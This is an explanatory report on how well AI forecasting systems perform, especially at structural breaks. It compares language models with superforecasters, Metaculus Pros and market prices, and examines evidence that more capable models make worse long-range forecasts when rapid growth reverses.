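| Average error, four quarters from the break | 2.05 | 0.93 |
| Increase in error | 1.75 | 0.28 |
| Time until error returns to its earlier average | Not within the table | Two quarters |

The measures of loss and recovery come from *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug et al., 2022). The first compares average performance in equal windows before and after a known break, and the second counts the time until performance first returns to its earlier level.

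To measure warning, researchers can ask a model at every date, including in calm periods, for the probability of a break within the next year. A model that gives 30% both before breaks and at all other times gives no warning. Haug et al. also define measures for programs that detect breaks after the fact: the share of breaks detected, the share of alarms that were false, and the delay. Researchers can adapt the first two to advance warnings. Each measure is easy to game on its own, since a program that raises an alarm at every step detects every break, and one that never raises an alarm has no false alarms.

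Loss at the break, like any score on cases chosen by their outcome, can favor a permanent pessimist, who has a low loss when disaster comes. It is therefore informative only when compared with the same forecaster's score in calm periods. Recovery is safer to measure from the date when published data show the break, because every forecaster can then see what has happened and the researcher is selecting cases by a feature visible at the time.

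One small error after a break may be luck, so researchers could require several in a row before counting a forecaster as recovered. If the world has become more volatile, errors may never return to their old level, even for a forecaster who has fully understood the change. The error of a simple model fitted to data from after the break is a more realistic target.

Simulated data allow a cleaner measure of the loss. *SynForecast* (2026) generated monthly series in pairs that were identical until one of them shifted to a new level. A statistical model that used the whole history coped well with a shift six months before the forecast. A neural network that saw only the last 18 months was strongly affected by shifts within that window, but hardly at all by earlier ones. Researchers could test a language model on the same pairs. With a real break, they can't observe what would have happened without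 it, so they have to compare the model with other forecasters.

### Which forecasters to compare with

The minimum baseline is the no-change forecast, which for a yes-or-no event is the event's past frequency. Comparing a model with this baseline shows whether the model has lost skill or the world has become harder to predict.

A simple statistical model is a harder baseline to beat because it shows how accurate a forecast based on the numbers alone can be. Lee and colleagues found that, in a simulated epidemic without vaccination, 19 of 24 language models beat a forecast based on the average change in other simulated epidemics. Only seven beat the standard epidemic equations, which used only figures that the language models had also received, so missing information doesn't explain why the other 17 did not.

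Unlike a statistical model, the crowd forecast also reflects news. It has to be made at the same time as the language model's forecast, because a few days can matter a lot at a break. The Philadelphia Fed's panel made its first forecasts of 2020 in February. A language model with an as-of date at the end of March would have information about the lockdowns that the panel lacked, so beating the panel would not show that the model was better at forecasting.

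Crowds may also draw on private knowledge or documents that the model never receives. To claim that a model fails "like humans", researchers therefore need people to answer the same questions on the same day with the same information. This comparison is expensive, and researchers cannot add it later because people, like language models, remember major breaks.

### What would count as collapse?

Researchers can measure a collapse with relative skill:

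relative skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score / no-change forecast's average score)

The score is 0 for a forecaster who matches the no-change forecast and negative for one who does worse. Researchers can calculate it for ordinary periods and for exposed periods, which are those that a preset rule marks as risky and those that follow a publicly visible break. Exposed periods must include false alarms, where the rule marked a period as risky but no break occurred.

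Suppose the model and a group of people both have a relative skill of 0.30 in ordinary periods, and researchers have decided in advance to treat differences below 0.10 as unimportant. The results in exposed periods might then look like this:

| Verdict | Model's skill | People's skill | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse like humans | −0.02 | 0.00 | Both lose their skill, by about the same amount |
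| Collapse worse | −0.40 | 0.00 | The model loses much more than people do |
| No collapse | 0.27 | Any value | The model's skill falls by less than 0.10 |

A fall in skill from 0.30 to 0.15 would be a partial loss. If the model lost its skill while people kept theirs, the verdict would be "collapse worse".

These verdicts also depend on the margins of error. A fall that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish "no collapse", because a small test can miss even a large fall. To establish it, researchers have to show that the whole confidence interval lies within a limit they set beforehand. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method to check whether models have changed. Showing that two forecasters' average Brier scores at breaks differ by less than 0.1 takes about 77 independent breaks, if the standard deviation of the difference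 is 0.3 and the forecasters are actually equally good. If the data are compatible with more than one verdict, the result is undecided.

The American COVID-19 ensemble's forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead wouldn't count as a collapse by this standard, because they kept beating the no-change baseline.

The results for the ensemble's case forecasts are less clear, because they beat the baseline but their 95% ranges were often far too narrow while cases were rising. Researchers should therefore test separately whether stated ranges remain reliable. They should also name their main score in advance, because Merrill and colleagues found that the Brier score and the CRPS can rank the same models in opposite orders.

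## How do language models compare with superforecasters and market prices?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were roughly level with top human forecasters in live tests, after being clearly behind a year earlier. But hardly any of the systems beat market prices. All these results are averages over mostly ordinary questions, so they don't show how people and models compare at a structural break.

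### ForecastBench

ForecastBench's superforecaster scores all come from one round, on 21 July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered a set of its questions. Karger and colleagues found that the superforecasters clearly beat the best model of the time. They were still ahead in October 2025, when Bastani and colleagues reported adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model.

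In March 2026 the benchmark began to report a Brier Index instead, on which higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

The scores are on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. Good Judgment pointed out that in April the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI system scored 75.8. Those figures correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059.

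Three months later the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, combines several models with repeated news searches. For each system, the institute calculated a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

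High p-values mean that the data are insufficient to distinguish two forecasters, not that the two are equally good. The institute itself reads the results as a sign of parity rather than of an AI lead, and notes that many of the systems' margins of error overlap a good deal.

By May, AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which scores only dataset questions. Early rankings on this leaderboard can reverse. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but three of them had fallen below by mid-April.

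The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because many are about one-off events, whereas forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up numbers and past frequencies. In July, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions too.

### Comparing a 2024 panel with a 2026 system

The superforecasters and today's systems answered different questions, so ForecastBench has to adjust for difficulty. For market questions it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due:

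adjusted score = average of (p − y)² − (c − y)²

where p is the forecast, c the price and y the outcome. A negative score means that the forecaster beat the price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated these scores from the benchmark's public data. On the 57 market questions from the 2024 round that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's system got −0.0220 on its own, later questions.

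This comparison assumes that the market was as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, the same adjusted score is harder to reach now, so the method underrates the newer systems.

Dataset questions have no market price, so a regression splits each score into a part for the forecaster and a part for the question. This requires some overlap in who answered which questions. Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.08 on questions where a reference model scored 0.12, and two years later a new system scores 0.07 on different questions where the same reference model scores 0.11. Both are 0.04 better than the reference model, so the method rates them equal.

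But the reference model's knowledge is now two years older. If age alone has worsened its score by 0.01, the new questions were easier than estimated, and the new system is actually 0.01 behind. ForecastBench therefore drops models from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Comparing 2024 with 2026 then presumably depends on a succession of models, and errors can accumulate from one to the next. The institute warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

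The published index can also mislead readers who compare scores from different months. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts never changed. Before computing the index, ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of its whole pool of market questions, and Dominus found that this average had risen by 36.9% over about four months. Cassi's August score of 76.6 was therefore ahead of the superforecasters' score that month, though well below their April score.

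A new superforecaster round would largely remove the need to extrapolate. The institute planned one for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus needs no such adjustment, because its professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same week. It picks ten Pro Forecasters for their record on the platform and combines their answers into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The bot team is the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros did not answer, so no bot is selected for being lucky on the shared questions.

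*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) is an analysis for Metaculus of the spring 2026 season. Pros and bots had 99 questions in common. Pros had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. Bots never saw the pros' forecasts, but they answered in the last 90 minutes, so they could sometimes use slightly later news.

On a yes-or-no question, the score is

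100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome / Pro team's probability for it)

and zero means that the teams did equally well. The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
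| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (implied by the p-value of 0.935) |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 0.3% less. The drop in the Pros' lead between 2025 and 2026 is far too large to be noise. The further change from spring to summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784), and the summer interval is consistent with a modest lead for either side.

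Only the best bots have caught up. A team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08. Four of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot that summer, down from nine in spring.

*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in September that an AI had for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to both people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August. De Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He has since started working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

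De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches. Metaculus (2026) releases new questions each week, but a season has only about fifty, according to Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. With so few questions and hundreds of entrants, the winner needs luck as well as skill.

Answering more questions also helps a forecaster rank higher. In the spring Cup, a bot that Metaculus built on Claude placed 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%, but it placed 33rd of 54 among people who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. The Pro series is better evidence because both teams answer every question and Metaculus decides in advance how the teams will be chosen.

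### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment published the fullest reply to the parity claim about a week after the announcement. The company sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but its arguments still deserve an answer, and the Forecasting Research Institute concedes some of them.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that ForecastBench compares improving models with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone, with many questions and little time, and hardly updated their answers. On average, about eight answered each question, whereas a basic Good Judgment project uses at least 16, working together. Research from the original Good Judgment Project found that teams beat individuals, so the 2024 scores probably understate what superforecasters can do.

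A reader of Bastani and colleagues' post made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters. A group's median is usually more accurate than its individual members. The objection was fair for GPT-4.5 but matters less for Cassi's system, which combines multiple models.

Much of Good Judgment's criticism does not apply to the Metaculus series, because its Pros are current, can talk to each other and face the same questions as the bots. Even so, the Pros had no clear lead over the bots in 2026. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as reporting that its Pros had won every contest "by a large margin". That matched the results up to mid-2025, but the spring 2026 analysis, published in September, does not support it.

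Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Two of the institute's examples of market questions asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases can provide much of the information needed to answer those. AI developers also now know which data series the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do in 2024.

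The strongest objection for a study of structural breaks is that a question about next month's value in a long data series mostly tests whether a forecaster can extend a pattern. A forecaster can have a high average score on such questions and still fail whenever the pattern changes.

In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, calls for a proper competition. The company wants people and AI systems to update their forecasts on a public dashboard, over different time horizons, on questions chosen by real decision-makers. It says it hasn't found that language models match superforecasters in its own client work, though it admits the sample is small.

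### Can anyone beat the market price?

GPT-4.5 often copied the market price that ForecastBench had shown it. Good Judgment suspects that newer systems do something similar, perhaps by looking up live prices, but says nobody has investigated this.

Dominus, a pseudonymous writer who published the code behind the recalculation, tried to measure how much forecasters add to the market price. Dominus analyzed 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none were significantly better.

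The test is somewhat harsh because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due. Forecasters saw a price from ten days earlier, which was less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 compared with 0.0767 for the later price. Copying the earlier price would give a Brier Index of about 70.9. Even so, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than that.

Only the superforecasters and Cassi's system beat the due-date price clearly when tested on their own:

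| | Adjusted score | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Dominus argues that these two need no correction for multiple tests, because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system. The institute singled that system out in July for its high ranking, which was based partly on the same forecasts, so its p-value is too low.

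ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. Without the price, and without the search tools that competing systems use, the models get a typical Brier Index of 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time. With the price they get 68.1, which is still lower than they would score by submitting the price unchanged, so on average their adjustments made the forecasts less accurate.

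It is harder to tell whether the best systems copy market prices. One anonymous entry among the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. But half of all market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where independent forecasters would often agree, and Dominus cautions that resemblance doesn't prove copying. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

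According to Good Judgment, an AI system matched the market in a Financial Times backtest on US interest rate decisions that started in November 2024 and controlled for the model's training cutoff. By the system's own explanation for one 2026 meeting, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. It is unsurprising that a system that starts from market estimates would match the market.

Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, they put its probability at 100%, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. A 92% forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.0064, compared with their 0. A difference that small at one meeting is weak evidence of who forecasts better.

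Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) also compares the company's superforecasters with Polymarket, on 16 US Senate races in November 2026. If the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.086 and the market's is 0.101. If the Republican wins, the scores are 0.108 and 0.130.

Good Judgment's forecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance in Iowa, compared with the market's 43%, and were more confident than the market of Democratic wins in Ohio, Michigan and Kansas. All four Democrats won, and these races account for about four-fifths of the lead in the first pair of scores. Errors in Senate races tend to go in the same direction across states in a given year, so the result is closer to one correct prediction of a Democratic wave than to 16 separate successes. The comparison did not include any AI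 systems.

### Adding a model to the market

A system that forecasts less accurately than the market can still add information to the market price. Alur and colleagues found this with the AIA Forecaster. On questions from heavily traded prediction markets, it did worse than the market price, but an average of its forecast and the price did better than the price alone. On easier questions from ForecastBench, it did about as well as the superforecasters, though this was in a backtest with small search leaks, which they documented.

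To see how that can happen, let w be the weight on the market, B₁ the market's Brier score and B₂ the system's. Let C be the average product of their errors, p − y, on the same question. The combined forecast then has a Brier score of

w²B₁ + (1 − w)²B₂ + 2w(1 − w)C.

With B₁ = 0.10, B₂ = 0.12, C = 0.09 and two-thirds of the weight on the market, the combination scores 0.098, slightly better than the market's 0.10. Giving the system a small enough weight improves on the market's score whenever C is smaller than B₁. A system that copies the market price makes the same errors, so C equals B₁ and the combination gains nothing.

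Combining a system's forecasts with market prices tests its original insight better than a leaderboard rank does, and the test is relevant to surprises. Suppose the market gives an event a 5% chance, the system gives it 40%, and it happens. A weighted average of about 17% gets a Brier score of 0.69, compared with the market's 0.90 (lower is better). Averaging dilutes the system's warning but keeps some of its value. However, the system must not give similarly high probabilities to too many events that don't happen, and the AIA result doesn't show whether the system's useful information concerned surprises.

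### What an average can hide about breaks

None of these published analyses reports how people, models and markets compare on surprise outcomes. The closest is Dominus's breakdown of 423,396 forecasts by how far the market price was from 50%. Forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%. But an event that happens after the market gave it a 3% chance is grouped with hundreds of near-certainties that turned out as expected, so the breakdown can't show who predicted it.

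Cassi's average adjusted score on market questions was 0.0047 better than the superforecasters', but this average doesn't show whether Cassi was better or worse when events were surprising. Suppose one question in twenty ends in a surprise. Cassi would have about the same lead if it were 0.094 better on the surprises and no better on the other questions, or if it were 0.10 worse on the surprises and 0.010 better on the others. Anyone preparing for a crisis would want to know which is true.

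Even a published breakdown would include few surprises in the human forecasting data. If one question in twenty were a surprise, the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions would contain about three, and a Metaculus season of 99 shared questions would contain about five.

Rare large differences may matter a great deal in the Metaculus data. In spring 2026 the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, yet the teams finished almost level because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. On a yes-or-no question, a very large margin is possible only if the losing side gave the actual outcome a low probability. Suppose the Pros say 5% and the bots 15%. The bots outscore the Pros by 110 points if the event happens and trail them by 11 if it doesn't. Some of the bots' big wins may therefore have come on outcomes that surprised the Pros. The published analysis doesn't show whether this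 happened, and on numerical questions a large margin can come from a narrower range instead.

People close to these contests disagree about what to expect at a structural break. De Neufville thinks an AI system's main advantage is that it can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed analysis, which would take a person far longer. Hatch argues that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, machines are "backward looking by definition". Past frequencies are indeed the first thing to become unreliable after a break. But human forecasters rely on them too, and a system that processes thousands of new documents may detect sooner that they no longer apply.

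Good Judgment cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 as evidence of human judgment under stress. Futures prices shifted to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and the Fed did keep raising rates. Good Judgment concludes that a system tied to market trackers can't avoid such an overreaction.

That may be true of systems tied to market trackers, though developers can leave those out. Good Judgment also chose this example after knowing the result. The bank's failure did not change the Fed's course, so holding forecasts steady was the best response. If the failure had started a wider banking crisis, the same steadiness would have looked like slow updating.

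Some bots have this steadiness written into their instructions. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible advice for a contest like the one in spring 2026, where 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". But a contest with few breaks can't show how much the advice would hurt accuracy when the world changes fast.

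Few questions in these contests ask what would follow if something unusual happened, which is what people planning for a structural break often need to know. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts around late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that models were still behind superforecasters on conditional forecasts.

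Alexander also gives an example of human and AI forecasters missing the same surprise. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters in both groups gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These famous mathematical problems each carry a million-dollar prize. In November, AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A contest between the two groups would have counted equal forecasts as a draw, even if both had scored badly.

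## Do more capable models forecast worse when rapid growth reverses?

More capable models do better on most forecasting questions, but Merrill and colleagues reported an exception in May 2026. When a quantity had been growing fast and could reverse, more capable models tended to make worse long-range forecasts. If that holds generally, someone who picks a model by leaderboard rank could end up with a worse forecaster just before an epidemic peaks or house prices crash.

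The study measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many public benchmarks. The 29 models' scores range from 114 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 155 (Claude Opus 4.6). For each task, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between capability and forecasting accuracy. This correlation is +1 if the more capable of any two models always forecasts better, −1 if it always forecasts worse, and 0 if there is no tendency either way.

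### From a strategy game to forecasting questions

The first results come from ForecastBench-Sim, a benchmark built on FreeCiv, an open-source game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. The researchers let software players compete, stop each game partway through, and convert it into a written report of about 350 lines. The report gives each civilization's treasury, cities, territory and technologies, their history at five-turn intervals, and a log of events such as changes of government. Language models read the report and forecast the state of the game at seven later dates. The games are new, so no training text contains the outcomes.

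One report, from turn 60, describes a civilization whose treasury had grown from 50 to 279. A yes-or-no question might be whether the treasury will be higher at turn 180 than at turn 60. For the matching numerical question, the model forecasts the size of the treasury as five quantiles, which the researchers score with CRPS. Other questions cover territory, population, cities, technologies and an overall score. In a June workshop paper on the benchmark, Lee and colleagues add questions that check whether a model understood the report. They can also edit a saved game before continuing it, to compare the same world with and without a change.

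The correlation between capability and accuracy on the numerical questions was +0.67 at the nearest date. It fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, to −0.42 at the furthest date (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02).

The negative correlation came from quantities that often fall. Treasuries dropped more than 40% below their peak in 91% of the worlds, and territory, population and city counts declined in 35 to 48%. At the furthest date, all four had negative correlations. The correlations were positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall in these games, and for the overall score. However, only the treasury correlation (−0.46) was statistically significant on its own. The correlation for the other three declining quantities together was −0.26, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

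Many of the 28 models in this comparison are closely related, such as three versions of one Mistral model, so they aren't 28 independent cases. Merrill and colleagues therefore drew one model at random from each of 16 release lines and repeated this 10,000 times. The correlation at the furthest date was negative in every draw, with a median of −0.61.

### An epidemic curve and a straight line

A strategy game has too many moving parts to show what causes the pattern, so the researchers also simulated 50 epidemics. They used the standard SIR model, which divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. Each day,

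new infections = β × S × I / N

and a fixed share of the infected recover. While almost everyone is susceptible, cases grow exponentially. On a random day between 70 and 149, a public-health measure cuts β by 30 to 70%, and cases eventually decline. The language models saw only the first 60 days, as bare numbers, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62.

In the control series, growth was linear before the same kind of drop. The correlation was +0.61, so a sudden drop alone does not put capable models at a disadvantage. When the drop after linear growth was permanent, the correlation was +0.70. The paper reports the main control inconsistently, as +0.52 in one appendix and as null in another, but none of the figures is negative.

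The difference makes sense because extending an exponential curve can go wrong by a huge factor. A number that grows by 10% a day becomes nearly 500 million times larger in 210 days, while a straight-line extension stays within a modest range. The simulated populations had at most a million people, but the prompts included neither this limit nor the fact that the numbers described an epidemic.

The study did not test models on cases where rapid growth continues. Such a test would matter to anyone choosing a model, because a model that extrapolates growth strongly would presumably do best when growth continues, and nobody knows beforehand whether it will. Merrill and colleagues, however, argue that the test would add nothing.

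### Two sizes of Llama

Models from different companies differ in much more than capability, so a second experiment used only Meta's Llama 3.1. It tested the 70-billion and 405-billion parameter models, each before and after post-training, for a total of four versions. Post-training turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Each version received the first 60 numbers of a series and continued it ten times. The series were 100 new epidemics and 100 straight lines.

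The table gives CRPS at 210 days (lower is better). The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme 10% of series at each end.

| Llama 3.1 version | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight lines, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before post-training | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion, after post-training | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405 billion, before post-training | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
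| 405 billion, after post-training | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the two together made them much worse than either alone. In the smaller model, post-training hardly changed the typical forecast but increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics. In the larger model, it increased the error at least tenfold on 63% of the epidemics and also made the typical forecast much worse. At 16 days ahead, all four versions were about equally accurate.

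This is the study's best evidence that something about capability itself causes the problem, but it has limits. The lines in this experiment were straight and never dropped, so they differ from the epidemics in two ways at once. Continuing a bare list of numbers is also an odd task for a model trained to follow instructions. Meta's post-training combines several steps, so it is unclear which one is responsible.

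### COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles

The pattern also appeared in real data when the models saw only numbers, with no labels:

| Data | Series | Forecast horizon | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| US house prices after December 2005 | 19 metropolitan areas | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
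| Consumer prices in hyperinflations | 12 episodes | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Measles cases, 1928–1962 | 1,339 state-seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

Leakage of the outcomes into training data can't easily explain these negative correlations. A model that recognized an unlabeled series as COVID-19 cases would probably have forecast it better, and more capable models seem more likely to recognize one, so leakage would tend to weaken the correlations.

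The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because growth had reversed in them, so these results can't show how often a capable model would do worse in practice. The 19 housing markets also went through the same national crash, so they count as far fewer than 19 independent cases.

The measles data are better evidence, because they include every state-season with adequate records. Each series begins with 12 weeks of case counts from the late-summer low. Two weeks ahead, more capable models forecast better (correlation +0.64). The advantage disappeared by eight weeks, and at 16 weeks the correlation was −0.42. But that negative correlation depends heavily on three Mistral models, which are not especially capable but forecast measles well. Without them, it was only −0.20 (p = 0.34).

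Unlike these measles peaks, the simulated epidemics involve a structural break, because the public-health measure changes how fast the disease spreads. The study therefore covers rapid growth that stops, whether or not a structural break stops it, but not breaks that begin in a calm period, such as the inflation surge of 2021.

Influenza did not show the pattern. Across 50 regional seasons of recent American data, the correlation was +0.14 (p = 0.50). With 27 models, that result is hard to reconcile with a true correlation as low as −0.4. Before testing either disease, Merrill and colleagues had specified that the pattern requires explosive growth, and influenza rises much less steeply than measles. They also tested severe influenza epidemics from 1919 to 1951 and found a correlation of +0.22, but with only seven models this is weak evidence.

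### How one quantile can ruin a forecast

The more capable models' loss of accuracy comes mostly from the 90% quantile. In the strategy game, the correlation between capability and accuracy for this quantile fell from +0.78 at the nearest date to −0.57 at the furthest. The 10% quantile showed no such change.

Suppose cases have been rising steeply. One model sets its 90% quantile at 1,000 and another at 10,000. With the pinball weights of 0.1 for outcomes below the quantile and 0.9 for outcomes above it, the losses are:

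| Outcome | Loss with a quantile of 1,000 | Loss with a quantile of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, growth reverses | 90 | 990 |
| 20,000, growth continues | 17,100 | 9,000 |

The model with the higher 90% quantile has a loss 900 larger than the other model's if growth reverses, and 8,100 smaller if growth continues. Their expected losses are equal when growth has a 10% chance of continuing, as they should be for a 90% quantile. The higher quantile is therefore a mistake only if the chance of growth continuing is below 10%.

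Merrill and colleagues describe the failure as capable models committing too strongly to growth, but their results complicate this. Only 61% of outcomes fell below the 90% quantiles in the strategy game at the furthest date, and 21% did for measles at 16 weeks, so most of the measles quantiles were far too low. Capability correlated with better calibration on this measure, at +0.53 for the game and +0.54 for measles.

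The more capable models have better-calibrated quantiles but still score worse on measles. Raising a quantile reduces the loss whenever the outcome is above the raised quantile, so the extra loss must come from the minority of forecasts where the outcome fell below it. Some of those forecasts were far too high. At 16 weeks, the Mistral models had an average CRPS of about 400 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4.1 Fast each averaged more than 100,000. Over 1,339 series, a single forecast with a CRPS of 134 million would be enough to produce an average of 100,000.

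The paper attributes the extra loss to routine seasons, when case counts stayed near the models' median forecast. That explanation doesn't fit measles well, because 90% of the outcomes were above the median forecast. They may have been high because they fell 16 weeks after the first 12, in roughly early spring, when measles was often near its peak. In many states, growth had probably not reversed yet.

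The models therefore usually forecast too few cases and occasionally forecast absurdly many. More capable models underestimated less often, but their absurdly high forecasts determined their average scores. A health department could catch those by rejecting any forecast larger than the state's population, but it would have no such easy check for forecasts that were too low.

House prices are an exception because they don't multiply a thousandfold in three years, so absurd extrapolation can't explain the negative correlation there. The correlation probably comes from a more ordinary tendency to predict that the boom will continue.

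### Why the Brier score ranks the models the other way

On the strategy game's yes-or-no questions, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. To check whether the type of question was responsible, the researchers took the quantile forecasts for the four quantities that often fall and calculated the implied probability that each outcome would be above the median for all the worlds. More capable models also did better when these probabilities were scored with the Brier score (+0.50), but they did worse when the original quantile forecasts were scored with the CRPS (−0.51).

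An example shows how this can happen. Suppose the outcome is 100, and two models put most of their probability on that value and the rest on a much higher one:

| Forecast | Brier score for "Will it exceed 500?" | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on 100, 20% on 1,000 | 0.04 | 36 |
| 90% on 100, 10% on 100,000 | 0.01 | 999 |

The second model has the better Brier score because it gave the wrong answer less probability. Its CRPS is 28 times as bad because the high value is far from the outcome. The Brier score for one question can't be worse than 1, but CRPS has no upper limit.

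The choice of threshold doesn't explain the result. For measles at 16 weeks, the researchers tried nine thresholds, from a value that 90% of outcomes exceeded to one that 10% exceeded. More capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold, with correlations between +0.28 and +0.55, but worse CRPS, with a correlation of −0.40. Since CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all possible thresholds, the more capable models almost certainly scored worse at case counts that hardly any real season reached.

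Merrill and colleagues conclude that tests of language models should report CRPS or a similar score as well as the Brier score. That is sensible, because a hospital needs to know how many patients might arrive as well as whether the number will pass some threshold. But when numbers can grow a thousandfold, average CRPS depends heavily on the few largest errors. Scoring on a logarithmic scale would reduce this problem. Taking the base-10 logarithm of each quantity in the pinball example changes the losses when growth reverses from 90 and 990 to 0.1 and 0.2. The bolder model still does worse, but its loss is two times the other model's instead of eleven. The paper does not report such scores for its main comparisons, so we don't know how much of the negative correlation would remain.

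### Does naming the data help?

A forecaster would normally know what the numbers describe. Adding only a warning that "the current trend may or may not continue" made little difference for COVID-19 (correlation −0.60) or hyperinflation (−0.50). For housing, the correlation moved to −0.26, which was not statistically significant.

Telling the models what they were forecasting had a larger effect, but not for every kind of data. When the prompt named the country and the start date of its COVID-19 series, the correlation rose from about −0.5 to +0.39. For housing, it rose by 0.86, to just above zero. It rose by only 0.36 for measles and 0.24 for the simulated epidemics, and did not change for hyperinflation.

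Capable models regained their advantage in the COVID-19 experiment, which seems encouraging, but the prompt may have helped the models recall the outcome. Nearly all of the models learned from text written after the first waves. A capable model could have used general knowledge that epidemics peak or recalled that cases in Italy fell in the late spring of 2020, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

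The simulated epidemics offer a cleaner comparison because there is no real outcome to recall. Naming the data in those tests reduced the disadvantage of capable models but did not remove it. One measles test added a single sentence that identified the series as a communicable disease, without naming measles, the state or the year. At 20 weeks, the correlation among 23 models moved from −0.50 to −0.08, but at 12 weeks only from −0.49 to −0.39. General knowledge therefore seems to help, but where recall was impossible or unlikely, it never gave capable models a clear advantage. Much of the larger COVID-19 effect may well be due to leakage.

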